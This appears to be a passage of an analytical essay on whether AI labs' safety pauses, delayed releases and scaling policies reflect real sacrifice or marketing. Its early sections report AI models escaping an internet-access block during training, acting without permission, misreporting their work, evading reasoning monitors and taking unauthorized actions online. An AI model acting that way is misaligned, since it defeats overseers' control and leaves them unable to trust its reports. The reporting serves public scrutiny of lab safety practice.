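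On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was such an alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

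OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defenses. The agents found several more ways out, which OpenAI fixed. The company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

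Any company whose software broke into strangers' computers would have to stop and repair it, if only to avoid lawsuits. These pauses are therefore better evidence of how the labs respond to accidents than of whether they would give up profit to prevent one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, Muse and the next Claude

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it after internal tests. The model carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

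Businesses don't want an assistant like that either, so caution was good product management too. Customers also waited only somewhere between two and seven extra weeks for an improved Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes.

It is doubtful whether the replacement fixed the faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety report on it. He says OpenAI found the replacement about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The comparison is with the older GPT-6 Astra, so the replacement could still be an improvement on the model OpenAI scrapped.

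Meta delayed a model in its Muse series that year over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta is an incumbent without public benefit status or trustees, so a company can postpone a launch without being independent or having a special structure.

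On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that is harder to explain as a response to an accident. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

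Rivals were gaining at the time. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up half of it.

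The hold on releases cost Anthropic less at first because it had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and these two will still be under six months old in April. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, which slightly eases the worry about the share price that legal experts raised with NPR. But investors may react differently if a delay lets a rival pull ahead.

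| Decision | What the lab gave up | How long | Were rivals gaining? | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Perhaps the first popular chatbot | About a year | Not visibly until ChatGPT | No customers waiting |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, February 2026 | $200 million contract, with billions at risk | Partly unresolved in June | Yes | Customers' trust |
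| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales | About two months | No close rival | Scarce computing, exclusivity |
| Anthropic pauses riskier RL, summer 2026 | Some training | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused | Security failure |
| OpenAI pauses RL, August 2026 | Training of upcoming models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused | Security failure |
| OpenAI pauses top models, September 2026 | Training and tool use | 11 days | Yes | Security failure |
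| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October release | Two to seven weeks | Yes | Model disobeyed users |
| Meta delays Muse, 2026 | A launch | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays the next Claude, November 2026 | Training time and new releases | At least six weeks | Yes | Protection from theft, new models to sell |

Neither independent lab is known to have completed a voluntary delay of three months or more since 2022, though Anthropic could now easily afford a three-month delay. The labs have not published how much revenue any of their voluntary delays cost them.

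### How Anthropic's commitment to pause disappeared

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its models advanced faster than the required safeguards. It also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

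People remembered the RSP's promise better than its exception. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast as he sailed past the sirens.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the numerical thresholds in its safety policy with descriptions that left more to its judgment. SaferAI, an organization that grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and safety goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

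Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Suppose a lab called Alder is about to build a dangerous new system. The risk of a catastrophe is 10% if Alder builds it now, 5% if Alder tests it for three months first, and 20% if a careless rival builds it first. If Alder has a four-month lead, it can finish its tests and still be first, so waiting halves the risk. If its lead is only one month, the rival overtakes it and waiting doubles the risk, so even a lab that cared only about safety would build the system now.

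This is a good argument, but it depends on Alder being right about its rival. If the rival would also have stopped for three months of tests, then Alder has doubled the risk without any benefit by hurrying. Each lab can tell itself that the others are less careful, and outsiders can't check the percentages.

GovAI, a research center on AI governance, largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning. It thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards. But many companies had modeled their policies on the RSP, and GovAI warned that they might now follow Anthropic in weakening them.

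*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that money mattered more than Kaplan's argument implies. Anthropic weakened the policy in steps as its valuation climbed, and version 3.0 came out the same month the company raised $30 billion. Investors who pay for rapid growth don't want the company to stop. But competition also grew fiercer over those years, so the timing fits both explanations. The change came months before the listing, so public stockholders can't have caused it.

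Anthropic later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust some oversight powers. Under version 3.2, the trustees can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This lets them check whether Anthropic has described a danger honestly, but it doesn't let them stop a training run.

Prediction market odds that Anthropic would ever pause under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) fell from about 33% to about 2%. Nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, the company delayed pretraining anyway. It has shown more willingness to wait than those odds suggested, but nobody could have used the RSP to force the delay.

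### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow a similar retreat. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

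The exception makes some sense, because OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give instructions for a cyberattack if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a careless lab releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may loosen its safeguards, and other labs may then cite that decision to justify loosening their own.

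OpenAI isn't publicly known to have used the exception, and in the summer of 2026 it tightened its rules instead. It has also promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI itself will decide which systems those are, and it reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, so outsiders have reason not to rely on its promise alone.

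### Three statements on slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to advance drastically faster and that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that labs give outside evaluators lasting access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide.

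Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but not to the limits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he was asking for a slowdown in which no lab would have to fall behind. The company had taken a similar position in June, when it supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

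Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A leader gains from an agreement that freezes everyone's position, but it can also wait more safely than anyone else because it can lose some of its lead and still be ahead. By the logic of its own revised RSP, Anthropic therefore had less excuse than its rivals for not acting alone.

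Anthropic's prospectus that autumn took much the same position on coordination as the September essay. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but that other kinds of pacing had to apply to the whole industry. But while Amodei had warned the public of an approaching catastrophe, the prospectus described the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business risk.

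On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than either document. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in the Hindustan Times. He said Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and did not make this depend on what other labs did.

These statements could be reconciled using a distinction Anthropic had made in August between pacing within a company and pacing across the field. A company can take extra time over its own model without agreeing to a limit on how fast the whole field moves. On that reading, the listing-day pledge is about Anthropic's own models, while the September essay and the prospectus are mostly about the industry.

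That works as long as Anthropic remains among the leading labs despite the extra time. Suppose it needed nine months to become confident in a model while Google kept releasing better ones. Under the pledge it would wait, but under the reasoning behind version 3.0 it would probably go ahead, because stopping would let others take the lead. Amodei's three statements are consistent for short delays but not for a long one, and he hasn't said which would take priority.

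Anthropic's actions since then fit the pledge better than the prospectus. Eleven days after the listing, it announced the six-week delay without waiting for other labs to agree. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models for 14 days, except in safety work. But Amodei wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic has committed to on its own, and he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

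Anthropic's CEO also wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a law would require Anthropic to stop in cases where its own policy no longer requires it.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The pledge to take as long as necessary has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides when it is confident enough, and its confidence has been wrong before. Anthropic admitted that before the July incidents, its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behavior it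 missed and started to work with embedded evaluators, who could tell the public if they disagreed with its judgment.

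## Are the safety missions marketing?

A reputation for safety helps a lab win customers, staff and political influence, so its mission works as marketing whether or not anyone planned it. The founders may still be sincere, but many of a lab's careful decisions are weak evidence of its motives, because a lab that cared only about money would often make the same ones.

Critics use the word "marketing" for four different charges: that the labs don't mean what they say, that they mean it but also use it to sell products, that they exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their technology is, and that they support regulation to burden their rivals. Someone who makes one charge may well reject another. The campaigners who protested at Anthropic's listing think the danger is real and the company is adding to it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the labs exaggerate it.

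### Do the labs mean it?

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. The speakers included Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI. "At this point, the companies are the problem," Coxon said, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Protesters complained that AI companies were getting rich while being reckless (KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders made about $280 million by selling shares in the offering, Bond reports.

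Those sales show that the founders have a motive to hurry, but not that they are lying. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, offers better evidence. It claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. The post's other complaint, that Anthropic has never clearly explained what evidence would make it stop, is easier for outsiders to check than what people were told in private.

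Defenders point to what Anthropic has given up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the charge of hypocrisy is wrong because refusing the Pentagon's terms hurt the company. Even some critics seem to accept that the staff are sincere. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, said at the protest that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, they believe in the mission so strongly that they no longer question how the company pursues it.

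### How could a lab prove it?

A lab could answer the charge of insincerity by doing something too expensive for an insincere lab to copy. Economists call this a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a degree could show employers that a worker was able, even if she had learned nothing useful, as long as less able workers found the degree harder to get.

Suppose two labs, Rowan and Hazel, are identical except that Rowan's directors care about harm to strangers and Hazel's care only about money. Either lab can spend $10 million to publish a safety policy and gain $200 million from the publicity. Both labs publish one, so outsiders can't tell from the policies which lab is sincere.

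Each lab also has a finished model that needs three more months of tests. Waiting would cost each lab $1 billion in sales but bring in $400 million through a better reputation. Rowan's directors also value the harm they would prevent at $900 million, so for them waiting is worth $300 million more than it costs. Hazel would lose $600 million by waiting, so it releases the model. The table shows both choices, in millions of dollars, and adds a case in which many more customers care about safety.

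| Choice | Cost | Gain from reputation | Rowan's net gain | Hazel's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | 10 | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| Delay when few customers care about safety | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | −600 |
| Delay when many customers care about safety | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 200 |

In the last row Hazel waits too, so a delay no longer shows which lab is sincere. A delay shows this only when the gain from reputation is between $100 million and $1 billion. Below $100 million, even Rowan would release the model early, so an early release doesn't prove that a lab is insincere.

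Customers may not mind that Hazel is pretending, since it ran the tests they wanted. But if a later model endangers only people who aren't customers, testing it will win little business, and Hazel will skip it. People who trusted Hazel because of its earlier delays would then be wrong to rely on it.

Hazel might even accept a loss now to be trusted later. If a reputation for care had raised Anthropic's share price by 1%, the company would have received about $900 million more from its listing, which would more than cover Hazel's $600 million loss.

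In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year, citing the risk of human extinction. Because the company needs a great deal of capital, the delay looks like a financial sacrifice for safety. But a lab with no interest in safety might also have waited. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that volatile markets had led other companies to postpone their listings, and that OpenAI was expected to list by early 2027.

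Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's precautions. Rivals who care mainly about profit will do so only if the precautions are profitable. If they do, the public will be safer, but Anthropic's sincerity will be harder to prove because its precautions will no longer distinguish it from its rivals.

### Does a reputation for safety pay?

Anthropic's IPO prospectus presents its safety mission as both a commercial strength and a possible expense. The company told investors that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility "and that the market will reward it", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. It also described its handling of risk as a "different approach from that of a typical company" (quoted in the Hindustan Times). But Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also called its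 safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear. In the opening letter, the founders warned that they may not always put profit first (Toyo Keizai's *＜時価総額300兆円超＞アンソロピックがIPO申請*).

There is little independent evidence about why customers choose Claude, and what exists points first to its coding ability. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, ahead of OpenAI's 25% and Google's 20%. It credited Claude's strength in coding and businesses' preference for closed models, which customers can use but not download. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, written for investors, also lists coding first. Its second reason is that banks, hospitals and law firms check a supplier's governance before they buy, and that Anthropic's trustees and published safety research reassure them.

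This is plausible, because a bank's compliance department may well prefer a supplier with independent trustees. But the site has an interest in a good story about Anthropic, and it doesn't estimate how many customers would have bought Claude anyway. Anthropic itself attributes Claude's spread to its usefulness. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company telling investors that people who "experience Claude's value firsthand" persuade their colleagues to adopt it.

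The consultancy Forrester says costs and trust matter to business customers (*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*). But a customer may trust Claude to keep its files private and follow instructions without having any opinion on whether Claude could help someone make a weapon. thezvi lists worries about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model among the company's third-quarter troubles. Customers with these worries were thinking about their own data, and a lab could satisfy them without protecting anyone else.

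The mission's larger financial benefit is probably in recruitment. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees accepted $200,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because of the mission, the company would save about $1.1 billion a year. An insincere lab would save just as much if its recruits believed in its mission.

### If safety and profit always coincided

Amodei answers the second charge by arguing that safety and commercial success go together, because businesses want models they can control. This is often true, but if it were always true, Anthropic wouldn't need its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because directors who cared only about the share price would make the same decisions. TIME wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had structured itself so that it would not need to cut corners for profit, which makes sense only if cutting corners can be profitable.

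Suppose 95 of a lab's 100 safety decisions also raise its profits. An insincere lab would make the same 95, so only the other five can show what the lab cares about. If one of those five concerns the most dangerous model, a good record on the 95 offers little reassurance about that decision.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (in a report carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación). Her example is competition from Chinese open models, which will probably answer requests that Claude and ChatGPT refuse. She asks whether the American labs will reconsider their guardrails if customers start to leave because of those refusals.

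It may be hard to tell whether a lab has passed this test, because public benefit is harder to measure than profit. A lab can report its revenue to the nearest million dollars, but there is no agreed way to weigh faster cancer research against a slightly higher chance of a cyberattack. Kreps worries about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people really believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that. A director who believes this could count every new customer as a public benefit and approve a hasty release without feeling that she had betrayed the mission.

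### Do warnings of danger advertise the technology?

Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) defines as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". Days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. An investor could easily take this to mean the technology was advancing extremely fast. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) describes the power to cause disasters as "part of the selling point" in the prospectus.

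Anthropic's draft prospectus had roughly 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, compared with about 38 out of 277 for SpaceX, which also owns an AI lab. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have told investors that their product could cause human extinction. But thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down a good deal, mentioning extinction only briefly. They can both be right, because the prospectus is more alarming than other companies' filings but milder than what Amodei tells the public. If Anthropic used fear mainly to raise its value, it would have had good reason to sound most alarmed when it was selling shares.

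The warnings may also have put off some investors. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, said companies that went public during the dotcom boom "could promise big, safe growth" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*).

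The labs' own claims are no longer the only evidence for some of the dangers they warn about. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people (The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). The following summer OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute caught a Claude model taking unauthorized actions online. These incidents don't prove that Anthropic's study was sound, but they make its warning harder to dismiss as advertising. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, a risk that no incident so far can confirm or rule out.

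LeCun has also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as data theft and the exploitation of workers. Such talk could distract people even if the warnings were accurate.

### Does support for regulation serve to burden rivals?

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people have to tame (404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules meant for the public to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).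 LeCun had made a similar charge in 2023 against Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023)).

In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Suppose a law requires $50 million of tests and audits a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but more than the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. If the law covers only large developers, as several duties in California's SB 53 do, the startup pays nothing, so Sacks's charge is much weaker against such laws.

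The case that safety missions are marketing is stronger for open models. Anthropic could easily follow a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. They also have a lot to lose without it, since developers on at least one platform have been quickly switching to open models.

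Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei said the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", Market Briefs reports. Neither reply addresses whether the rules would help Anthropic. Amodei's argument about open models is more relevant. He says that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. This is true whether or not Anthropic profits from saying it. Supporters of open models reply that they value these models because no single company controls who uses them.

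Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, has nearly the opposite complaint from Sacks. He thinks the big AI companies have proposed rules so weak that they amount to self-regulation. Rules can be too weak to protect the public and still burden small rivals, for instance if they require a lot of paperwork but never block a release.

### What would count as evidence?

Each charge predicts something different about how a lab will behave:

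| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The mission is insincere | The lab drops expensive precautions that outsiders can't check | It lets a rival overtake it to finish its tests, with no accident or customer forcing it to wait |
| The mission is sincere but mainly sells products | The lab tests for harm to customers and neglects harm to strangers | It keeps paying for tests that no customer asks about |
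| Warnings are advertising | The lab sounds more alarmed to investors than to regulators or its own staff | Independent testers find dangers as serious as the ones it described |
| Regulation is meant to burden rivals | The lab opposes exemptions for small developers, or supports only rules it already meets | It supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals |

Much of this evidence is hard to get because the labs choose what to publish. A lab that wanted only a good reputation would announce every sacrifice, so announced sacrifices are the ones most likely to be marketing. If a lawsuit or a former employee revealed that a lab had quietly given up $1 billion to finish its tests, that would be better evidence of sincerity than another published pledge.
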